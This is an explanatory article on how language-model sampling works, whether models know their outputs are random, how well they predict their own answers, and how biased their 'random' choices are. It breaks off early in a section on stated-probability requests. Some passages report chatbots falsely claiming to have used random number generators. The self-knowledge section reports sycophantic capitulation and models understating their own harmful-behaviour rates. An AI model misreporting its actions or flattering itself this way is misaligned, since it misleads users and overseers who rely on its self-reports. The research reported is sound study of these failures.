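# Whether language models know that their outputs are random, and whether they can randomize on purpose

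## Where does the randomness in a language model's output come from?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A separate, much simpler program called the sampler then picks one piece at random according to those probabilities. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its reply by repeating these two steps hundreds of times or more. Because the picks are random, a user who sends the same question twice can get two different answers.

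People increasingly want this randomness to produce outputs in particular proportions. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents want the answers to vary as real people's do. A teacher wants the right answers in a quiz to be A, B, C and D equally often, and a rock-paper-scissors player wants to be unpredictable. In each case the model has to produce certain frequencies over many runs, usually without access in one run to the outputs of the others. Whether models can do that, and whether they know that another run could have gone differently, depends a good deal on what information passes between the network and the sampler.

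### One coin flip, step by step

Suppose a user types "Flip a coin and answer Heads or Tails". Software splits the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network processes the whole sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which yields probabilities that sum to 1. In this example, Heads gets about 0.6, Tails gets about 0.4, and all other tokens share the tiny remainder.

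The sampler then draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It adds up the token probabilities in order until the running total passes *u*, and picks the token where that happens (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025, *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models*). With Heads first in the order, a *u* of 0.25 gives Heads and a *u* of 0.83 gives Tails. This draw is the only random step. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025), a formal note on simulating a coin toss with a language model, treats the random numbers as outside inputs to a deterministic function, so the same prompt and the same random numbers give the same text. In practice, the numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, which computes random-looking values from a starting value called a seed.

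The program appends the drawn token to the text and runs the network again. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that the program looks up the drawn token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and uses that as the network's next input. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that the user's request is by then only the start of a growing sequence.

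The sampler returns only the word Heads to the network, without the random number *u* or any indication of how probable Heads was. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard generation discards the probabilities after the draw. The network also doesn't receive the sampler's settings unless someone writes them into the prompt. If many copies of the same request are running at once, none of them can communicate with the others.

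Some designs give the model information about the sampling that ordinary generation leaves out. Draxler and Will's group built a network that takes the random numbers as input, which lets it predict several tokens at once. This made generation 2.4 times as fast on their benchmark. Zhuang and colleagues fed the model a blend of the drawn token and the probabilities it was drawn from, which raised scores on reasoning and coding tests by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

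### What temperature and top-p do to the odds

Between softmax and the draw, the sampler can reshape the probabilities. The best-known setting is temperature, *T*, which divides every logit before softmax. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula in terms of logits, and since each probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, one can write the same thing in terms of probabilities:

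new probability of option *i* = *p_i*^(1/*T*) ÷ (the sum of *p_j*^(1/*T*) over all options *j*)

If a network correctly assigns a probability of 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B, then at *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2, the squares are 0.49 and 0.09, and A's share rises to 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. At *T* = 2 the exponent is one half, the square roots are about 0.84 and 0.55, and A's share falls to about 60%. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the sampler takes the most probable token, which here is always A.

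Equal probabilities behave differently. If two options have the same probability, they have the same power of that probability too, whatever the exponent, so a fair coin stays fair at every temperature above 0. (At exactly 0 there is a tie, and the software has to break it somehow.)

The other common setting is top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling. The sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.9 and two options split 95/5, the sampler keeps only the first option, because 0.95 is already above 0.9. A 70/30 split stays the same, because 0.70 is below 0.9 and the sampler has to keep both options.

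| Network's probabilities | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | tie | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 70/30 | 100/0 | 84/16 | 70/30 | 60/40 | 70/30 |
| 95/5 | 100/0 | 99.7/0.3 | 95/5 | 81/19 | 100/0 |

Top-p improves prose by cutting off tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to derail a long text. The same cut also removes a rare outcome that the user asked for. A related setting, top-k, keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. When *k* is 20, this doesn't affect a coin flip, but it removes eighty of the options for a random number from 1 to 100 if each number is a single token.

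These settings can affect experimental results. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, ran Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, at its recommended settings: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. If a network put exactly 90/10 on two options, this temperature would change the split to about 97.5/2.5, and top-p, if applied next, would make it 100/0. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, used temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leave the network's probabilities unchanged, so their results are easier to attribute to the network itself.

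A network could in principle compensate for the sampler's temperature if it had that information. To get a 70/30 split from a sampler running at 0.5, the network would have to output probabilities of about 60/40. But the correction is different for every temperature, so a network without that information can't choose the right one. With top-p sampling at 0.9, no pair of probabilities on two single tokens can produce a 95/5 split, because the sampler keeps the rarer token only when the more common one has a probability below 0.9.

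The sampling settings do not explain most of the trouble, though. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that the logits of the top two options in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, differed by more than 14 on some tasks. A gap of 14 makes the top option about 1.2 million times as probable as the second. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85, so the temperature would have to be near 17 to produce it, and OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. Very high temperatures also make irrelevant tokens more probable, along with the one the user wants. When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, the models increasingly failed to give a number in the requested format.

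If the sampler is passing on uneven probabilities, they may come from training, which happens in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities are forecasts of how a document would continue. The second, post-training, uses demonstrations and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training changes the logits, but both kinds of model can use the same sampler.

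### Setting the odds, or using a draw that has already happened

There are two quite different ways for a model to give a random answer, and they are easy to run together.

One way for a model to randomize on purpose is to put the right probabilities on the answer token. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the network has to produce a logit for A that is 0.85 higher than the logit for B, and the sampler then draws the answer.

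The other way is for the model to compute its answer from tokens sampled earlier. Suppose a model first writes a digit, with all ten digits equally likely, and follows the rule that 0 to 6 means A and 7 to 9 means B. If the digit is 4, A should then have a probability close to 1. This last step needs no randomness, because the randomness came from sampling the digit, which the network can read. Equal odds on ten digits also stay equal at any temperature above 0, while 70/30 odds on a single token change with the temperature. However, the method gives 70/30 odds only if the model does make all ten digits equally likely.

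Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which makes it harder to read their odds off their logits. A model's reasoning may arrive at "7" several sentences before the final answer. The probability of 7 in the final answer will then be close to 1, even if the reasoning would have led to a different number on another run. Gu and colleagues therefore turned the reasoning off when they examined logits, and otherwise counted finished answers.

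Answers can also span several tokens. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same word, so the first token doesn't show which was chosen. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines the probability of an outcome as the sum of the probabilities of every complete response that states it, which covers all these cases. A model that reasons at length has too many possible responses to add up, so researchers run it many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

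### Three ways to collect many draws

How they run it matters more than one might expect.

With independent calls, the experimenter sends the same prompt many times, and no run has access to the others' outputs. Zhao and colleagues sent a thousand requests of the form "Generate exactly ONE random number", followed by the name of a distribution. Every call samples from the same probabilities. The noise in the observed frequencies shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of calls, but if the probabilities don't match the requested distribution, the total error levels off above zero.

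Sequential sampling also takes one draw per call, but the prompt includes earlier draws. Gu and colleagues included either the full history or only the last value. With the full history, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, produced the digits 0 to 9 at reasonably close to equal frequencies, though it tended to avoid values it had just produced. With only the last value, it did much worse and switched back and forth between low digits and 7.

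In batched sampling, the model writes all the draws in one response. Zhao and colleagues asked for a thousand values at once and Gu and colleagues for 1,024. Each value can depend on the ones before it, so a model that has written too many heads can then write more tails. This brings the totals closer to the target, but flips of a real coin are independent. In one batch that Gu's team examined, the digits repeated every ten values. Such a pattern can give each digit the right frequency, but anyone who has seen the first ten values can predict the rest. The first value in each batch has no earlier values to balance against, so it is much like a value from an independent call. Across repeated runs, these first values did not follow the target distribution.

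A good batch is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves across independent calls. Only the independent test is relevant to a simulated survey that makes one call per respondent, or to a quiz generator that writes one question at a time.

### Putting a number on the miss

The target distribution is the set of frequencies requested in the prompt. Total variation distance is the usual measure of how far a model's distribution is from the target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions across all options, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

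Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30, in 200 independent calls at temperature 1, and got A every time. The distance between the observed and requested distributions is half of |1.00 − 0.70| + |0.00 − 0.30|, or 0.30, which means 30 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the request. When the researchers swapped the two target probabilities, the model switched to B, so it was evidently responding to the instruction.

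This number gives little weight to rare events. A model that never produces the 5% option of a 95/5 target still scores 0.05, close to a perfect 0. Arabi and colleagues also stress that even a perfect sampler will usually score above 0, because a finite set of draws rarely matches its odds exactly. With 200 draws, the expected distance from chance is about 0.03 for a 70/30 target and about 0.27 for a random number from 1 to 100, where there are only two draws per option on average. Arabi and colleagues subtract this expected distance and report what is left.

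### Three things "knowing" could mean

A model may know that language models generate text by sampling. Explanations of softmax and temperature are common in published writing, and a model can repeat them without having any information about the probabilities of its own answers to any question.

A model would need a separate ability to forecast how often it would give each answer. In tests by Jang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o answered heads in 85% of coin flips. If it had this ability and was asked what it would answer over a hundred new conversations, it would say something like "85 heads". Researchers call this forecast a self-prediction and can check it by running the hundred conversations.

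The remaining ability is producing a spread of outputs on request, and it requires neither of the others. A network with equal logits for Heads and Tails would act as a fair coin at any temperature above 0, even if it knew nothing about sampling. A correct forecast doesn't guarantee control either, since a model might predict that it will choose one side 85% of the time and still be unable to lower that to 50%.

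Describing a target distribution is also easy to mistake for self-prediction. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the 70/30 target in a single response, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. This correctly described what the prompt asked for, but it would have been wrong as a forecast of the model's own 200 answers, which split 100/0.

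## Do models know that another run could give a different answer?

Models can explain sampling in general, but they often describe their own sampling incorrectly. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, to estimate its own sampling temperature. In most runs it replied that, unlike "traditional language models", it had no such setting, when in fact its temperature was set to the default of 1.0. In some other replies it took the question to be about body temperature.

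Chatbots also claim to have used tools that they did not use. In an anecdote from an online forum, one user asked several versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to flip a coin. Each answered heads, then tails when asked again, and many said they had simulated a fair coin or used a random number generator. The user gave no counts. Such a claim may be true if the chatbot can run code, but without a tool, the only random numbers are the ones the sampler uses.

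A model can describe a coin flip in its chain of thought: "I'll flip a coin in my head. It lands on tails." No flip took place before the word "tails" appeared. The sampler did pick that word at random, but the text doesn't show whether the odds were 50/50 or 95/5.

Such sentences probably come from the training text, in which many people describe coin flips and explain random number generators. In an example unrelated to gambling, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Human poets do this and write about it, so a network that has learned to continue text can produce the same account. For the same reason, even a correct statement such as "my answers are sampled, so another run might differ" is weak evidence that the model knows this.

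Comșa and Shanahan therefore count a self-report as introspective only if the internal state it describes helped to produce the report. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered HIGH. This case meets their requirement because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgment.

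The judgments were not always right, and the two researchers offer the examples to clarify a concept, not to measure accuracy. The information also came from the text, so another model or a human reader could have made the same guess. A model that correctly guesses "high" still has no estimate of how often it would have written a different sentence.

### No fixed answer need exist

A guessing game shows why a model need not have a settled answer before its output is sampled.

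In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) built a ten-question version of 20 Questions for physics classes. The instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object, but they don't name one. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends it the whole conversation with every new question. After the game, students can regenerate the answer to any question from the same conversation history.

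In the published example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had already answered that its object was man-made. It then answered "yes" when asked whether the object was relatively small, and the game ended at a lamp. When Tufino went back and repeated the question about size, the model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. Its justifications changed with its answers, describing the object as compact enough to carry in one reply and as typically too large in another. Tufino then continued the game from one of the "no" answers. This time the model answered that the object was not fixed in place, transported people and had four wheels, and the game ended at a car.

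Both games had the same text up to the question about size, so they also had the same probabilities, apart from small computing differences. If the network had already selected a lamp, it should not have gone on to describe something that carries people. At most, it favored some objects, and one unlikely token was enough to change that.

This is a single game, and with 16 draws the true chance of a "no" could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. The game also doesn't show whether the network had any usable information about that chance. But it does show that, after the first question, a correct answer to "What are you thinking of?" would have been a list of objects with a probability for each.

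### Can a model predict its likeliest answer?

Most tests of self-prediction don't require a model to know that another run could give a different answer. If a model that answers heads in 85% of coin flips predicts "heads" for the next conversation, it has correctly named its most likely answer, but a model that always answered heads would make the same prediction.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to study this in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*. They used number sequences with more than one valid continuation, just as 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 (doubling) or 7 (adding one more each time). They asked an OpenAI model for the next number in one conversation and for the rule behind the sequence in another, and counted the two replies as consistent if the rule produced the number.

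GPT-4 was consistent 82% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 75% and the older text-davinci-003 67%. The researchers calculated that these figures would have been between 8% and 16% if the models had chosen independently among valid answers. They then asked each model whether its number fitted its rule. The two weaker models tended to call their answers consistent when they were not, while GPT-4 underestimated its own consistency.

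Bartsch and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, so they measured agreement between answers to two different questions, not the spread of answers to one. Judging whether a given rule fits a given number is also partly arithmetic. The result is still a useful warning from an earlier generation of models, because GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three yet badly misjudged itself. Telling the models to choose randomly where several answers were valid made little difference to consistency, though the sampler makes no random draws at temperature 0.

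Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested more directly whether models can predict their own responses. They asked a model hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, they gave it only the prompt and compared its response with the prediction. If the model completed the phrase with "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". They did not allow a chain of thought when the model made its prediction, because it could then have written out the response and inspected it.

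Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. The team then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. After GPT-4o was trained on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new kinds of tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To find out whether the examples alone explained this, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted its own behavior 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model in general, correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35%.

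The team trained and scored the models on answers given at temperature 0, so these accuracy figures apply only to the most likely answer. A model could score 100% without any indication that another run might give a different answer.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces a later test, the Second Chance Game, which doesn't require the model to state a prediction. The model first answers a set of questions. In a new conversation, it sees one of the questions again with its earlier answer blanked out. It is told that the answer was wrong, which may be false, and that it must choose a different one. A model that can anticipate what it would have said can avoid repeating that answer.

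Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the message was that the earlier response had been lost in transmission, and calculated:

normalized lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) ÷ (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. Many of the newer models scored above 0, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

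A model could also get a positive score without anticipating anything, and Ackerman checked for three ways of doing so:

- It might choose at random. But nearly all the models beat chance on questions that they had originally got wrong, which random choice would not achieve.
- It might pick an implausible option. Most models instead tended to move to the option that had been their second choice, though for several of them Ackerman could not rule this strategy out.
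- It might make its choice noisier. Several models did spread their probabilities more widely in the game than before, and so could have succeeded this way.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain. A preliminary write-up of the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, was more cautious and made an exception for only one of the models it covered. In that report, the share of changed answers that went to the model's second choice ranged from 43.5% to 73.1%, compared with about 33% for picking at random among the three remaining options.

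A model can prefer its second choice without knowing the whole distribution. If the instruction merely lowers the score of the top option, the runner-up becomes the most probable answer without the model predicting how often either would occur. Ackerman recorded the most likely answer as the one to avoid, so this again tests knowledge of the most likely answer, not of the spread. A model might also treat "your answer was incorrect" as a hint that the obvious option is a trap, and avoid whatever looks obvious. A version in which it had to avoid another model's answer would help to separate the two explanations. In the ICLR 2026 slides for *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) also concedes that the models may have learned facts about their own knowledge in post-training.

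### Is the model just answering the question?

The most serious objection to Binder's experiment is that the model may ignore the hypothetical. When asked for the second character of the response it would give, it may just work out the second character of the mountain's name. Its prediction would then match its own answer more often than another model's prediction would, because the same network is completing the same phrase. On this view, fine-tuning taught the models to disregard the words "suppose you were asked", which had previously confused them.

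The researchers replied that the model can't simply repeat its usual answer, because it has to compute "Fuji" without writing it down and then find the second letter. They also pointed out that the second model failed to learn the same facts from thousands of examples, so the facts were not available from the training data. In the paper, Binder and colleagues call the proposed mechanism self-simulation, and their definition of introspection allows it. People learn about themselves this way too. They may discover what they would do in the trolley problem by imagining themselves at the lever.

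I think the two sides mostly agree about what the network does and disagree about whether to call it introspection. The failures fit self-simulation rather well. Even after training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story or the length of a response. A person who dislikes violent films can predict that they would review one negatively without composing the review, but a network that has to work out the actual words first would struggle, because it can't compose a whole review within the computation that produces one token.

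Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) provide some further evidence in *Me, Myself, and π*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts, each paired with an arbitrary word from a list of 50 that the model had to give as its first or second word. The training contained no questions about the model itself. Afterwards the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", as one would expect if giving the word and predicting it draw on the same computation.

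Whatever we call this computation, a model that works out what it would say gets an answer, but not the information that the same prompt could have produced a different one.

### Can it predict the spread?

Binder's group did look at spread in one part of the study. For 1,000 prompts, they sampled the real response and the hypothetical answer 20 times each at temperature 1. Suppose a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" in 70% of its responses and "e" in 30%. When asked what the second character of its response would be, a well-calibrated model should say "a" 70% of the time.

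Training Llama 70B on its own behavior reduced the average gap between the two sets of frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 on sequences of animals. Training a different model on the same behavior gave a gap of 21.3. The improvement is more surprising than the accuracy results, because the training examples contained only the answers at temperature 0, not how likely the alternatives were. GPT-4o gave similar results for a range of properties, but Llama's results were weaker outside this example.

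Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may be simulating a whole distribution. In one sense it must be, because there is no random draw between reading the question and producing the letter, so a single pass through the network has to turn its probabilities for cat, bear and bat into probabilities for "a" and "e". But a plain question about the second letter of the next animal would require the same thing. Each run also produces only one letter, and the 70% appears only when the experimenter counts the letters across runs. The experiment therefore measures whether two sets of answers have the same spread, which is a weaker achievement than stating that spread in one response.

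Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger ability in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* by trying to get a model to put its whole range of answers into one reply. If it would usually name Paris as the main city of France but sometimes Toulouse or Marseille, a good summary would mention all three and indicate which was most likely. The prompt states no probabilities here, so the model has to supply them itself.

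Scoring such a summary is not straightforward, since it means comparing a sentence with a distribution over sentences. The researchers start from a definition. Let *A* be a collection of the model's sampled answers, *S* the summary and *B* a new answer to the same question. An ideal summary satisfies

*p*(*B* | *A*) = *p*(*B* | *S*)

so that reading the summary is as good for predicting the next answer as reading all the samples. To measure this, they take a new answer and hide one word. A second model, acting as judge, guesses the hidden word once with the summary in its prompt and once with 50 sampled answers. The distance between the two sets of guesses, averaged over words, answers and questions, is the SelfReflect score, and lower is better.

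The score usually detects missing possibilities. In 95% of cases, it ranked a full summary above one that gave only the majority answer. It is less sensitive to wrong odds. In 74% of cases, it ranked a summary with verbal likelihoods above a bare list of the same options.

Kirchhof and colleagues compared four kinds of reply on 3,000 factual questions. The first was the model's answer at temperature 0. For the second, they asked the model to summarize all the answers it considered possible. For the third, they asked it to reason about the possible answers before summarizing them. For the fourth, they showed the model several of its own sampled answers and asked for a summary. The table gives scores in thousandths.

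| Model | Answer at *T* = 0 | Summary on request | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For these models, asking for a summary did not help, and reasoning first generally made the results worse. Across all 16 models, neither method consistently beat giving a single answer. Models trained specifically to reason did no better. Qwen3 32B scored 93 with a single answer, 96 with a summary after reasoning, and 85 when given 20 samples to read.

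The single answer is harder to beat than it looks, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half the questions, and no summary can improve on that answer for those questions. The model didn't reliably distinguish these questions from the rest. In 36% of cases, its reasoned summary offered several possibilities when its actual answers contained only one. It seems to have listed answers someone might plausibly give, whether or not it would give them itself.

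Such lists of possible answers can be useful even when they poorly predict what the model would say in its next hundred replies. By one measure, the reasoned summaries contained the true answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the single answers.

The models did well when they could read their own samples. On a separate set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples scored 88, while human summarizers working from such samples scored 90. So the models could adequately summarize a spread of answers, but they lacked information about their own spread until they could get it from the text, much as Gemini could judge its temperature from its sentence about elephants. Bartsch and colleagues had found related mixed results in 2023. In their tests, text-davinci-003 put appreciable probability on alternative continuations that it hadn't chosen, and the models could generally name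 alternatives when asked.

SelfReflect is the most direct test of spread among these studies. It covers only open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show whether the strongest current models would do better.

### Can it predict where its own reasoning will end up?

A reasoning model also has to predict where its chain of thought will lead. Two chains of thought that start from the same prompt can reach different conclusions, and the model makes its forecast before writing either one.

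Introspect-Bench, a set of tests by Naphade and colleagues, includes moral dilemmas with two possible actions. The team kept only dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed enough. They had a model reason about each dilemma ten times and averaged its probabilities for the two actions. Then they asked the same model to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. As a baseline, they also had it answer each dilemma immediately, with no mention of a prediction.

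They compared the distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they come apart. For two actions with reasoned probabilities *p_A* and *p_B* and predicted probabilities *q_A* and *q_B*, it is

*p_A* ln(*p_A*/*q_A*) + *p_B* ln(*p_B*/*q_B*)

Suppose the model's probabilities after reasoning average 80/20. A prediction of 70/30 then gives a divergence of about 0.03, while an immediate answer with probabilities of 50/50 gives about 0.19. Here the prediction contains information that the immediate answer lacks. The researchers report a similar result for GPT-5.2, whose predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned probabilities than its immediate answers were.

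This doesn't quite show that GPT-5.2 knew how its answers would vary, because the researchers averaged probabilities and did not count choices. If ten runs each end with a probability of 0.6 for the first action, and the model takes the more probable action, it makes the same choice all ten times. If five runs end near 0 and five near 1, the average is about 0.5, and the choice depends entirely on the run. Ten runs that all end undecided at 0.5 have the same average. The test therefore concerns more than the most likely action, but it doesn't measure whether the model knows how often repeated runs would choose each one.

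The objection about simply answering the question also applies here. A prompt that asks what the model will eventually decide may just make it analyze the dilemma more carefully. The team's own analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests this. With the prediction prompt, the model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each earlier part of the text, was spread more widely in one late layer. Transferring that pattern to the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two responses in the example they examined. The researchers conjecture that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would. If so, better analysis of the dilemma could improve the prediction without any information about the model's own habits.

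A comparison with other models partly answers this. Across the benchmark's four kinds of task, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). Some of those tasks don't concern spread. In one, the model must name the word that will come at a given position in its reply, and scores on that task ranged from 38% to 60%.

### Self-knowledge, or knowledge of chatbots in general?

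The predictions discussed so far mostly concerned a single word, letter or decision. The results are least encouraging when models are asked about broader tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models behaved in certain ways under different conditions and asked the models to predict those rates. Their nine evaluations included tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back.

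The tests covered six small and mid-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they saw their own measured rates from other conditions, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. These gains may not reflect self-knowledge, because predictions that didn't require it had higher correlations. When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers had a correlation of 0.28 with each model's behavior. The average of what other models said about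 themselves reached 0.35. An outside model that read the target's past record reached 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the target using the same record.

A lack of differences between models can't explain this on its own. Models find the same subjects hard on general capability, so there was very little individual behavior to predict there, but on some evaluations with tools, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The larger models were not detectably more accurate about themselves.

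Mentioning the model itself did consistently make the predictions more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, but the measurements showed that it did.

These rates are more like the frequencies in a coin flip than a single predicted word is, but they don't measure how much the answers to one prompt vary. A model that gives way on 40% of chemistry questions may sometimes give way on every question, or it may always give way on the same 40% of them. Only in the first case could another run of the same question easily turn out differently. A good score would therefore not have proved that a model knew how much its answers to one prompt vary. The poor scores do suggest that a model's general account of how often it does something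 is unreliable.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record could improve its predictions about the behavior in question. But the training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviors. Binder and colleagues had a more hopeful result on short answers. They took a GPT-4o already trained on questions about itself and changed its responses by training it further on examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior only 21.7% of the time. One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that a model can work out a one-word answer when asked, but can't do the same for a rate over hundreds of situations. For a rate, it has to rely on a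 general description, which may be out of date or may never have been about that model.

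## How far off are models when asked for one random choice?

A model could simulate a fair coin flip without being able to predict its own answers, so researchers test the two abilities separately. To test random choice, they count the model's answers across many independent calls.

Jang and colleagues got heads in 85% of 200 calls to GPT-4o, or about 170 flips. A fair coin would average 100 heads, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure) of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. GPT-4o was 70 heads above that average, which is 9.9 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that a fair coin would give a result this lopsided about twice in ten trillion trillion sets of 200 flips.

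### Favorite numbers

The coin was one of GPT-4o's better results. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls and gave only 15 different numbers in total. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When asked for a random letter of the alphabet, it chose G 47% of the time. Its random decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, a range that should contain only about half of them.

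Forbidding GPT-4o's favorite answer didn't make its choices even. With 42 ruled out, the model never gave it, but it chose 37 in 52% of its answers. With 7 ruled out, 3 came up 71% of the time. Forbidding the favorite helped more with letters. Without G, the most common letter was K, at about 16%, and the model used 22 of the remaining 25 letters, though the distribution was still far from even.

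Other models also choose certain numbers too often. Each row below comes from 200 requests for a random number from 1 to 100, and the last row gives roughly what a fair sampler would produce.

| Model | Most common number | Its share | Different numbers seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
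| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Fair sampler | any | about 3% | about 87 |

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models were poor at tasks such as flipping coins, rolling dice and picking decimals between 0 and 1 (Liu 2023; Hopkins et al. 2023; Harrison 2024; Van Koevering and Kleinberg 2024; all as described by Gu et al.). These studies mostly tested models that answered without reasoning first, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they left open whether reasoning models would do better.

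Gu and colleagues tested several reasoning models with 1,024 calls per distribution. For the digits 0 to 9, they used a chi-square test, which adds up (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over all ten digits, where *O* is the number of times the model gave a digit and *E* is the expected count, here 102.4. A fair sampler's total would exceed 17 less than 5% of the time. If a model gave the digit 7 in 300 calls, that digit alone would add 381 to the total.

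Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro all failed this test and similar tests for decimals and the bell-shaped normal distribution. Even the mildest failure, by Gemini 3 Pro on the normal distribution, would occur by chance only about twice in 10^42 attempts. Such a small probability shows that a bias is real, but not that it is large. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time would also usually fail such a test with 1,024 flips. The shares in the table are a better guide to how much the bias matters.

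The reasoning text often described the requested distribution correctly, but the draw still wasn't fair. In one published example, according to a summary of its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got a 3 from a random number generator and then answered 8. Turning reasoning off didn't help either. Qwen3-8B then gave 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

### A request for 49% gets almost none

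Most of those requests gave every option the same chance. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) instead asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. They varied the probability and made 100 calls at each setting.

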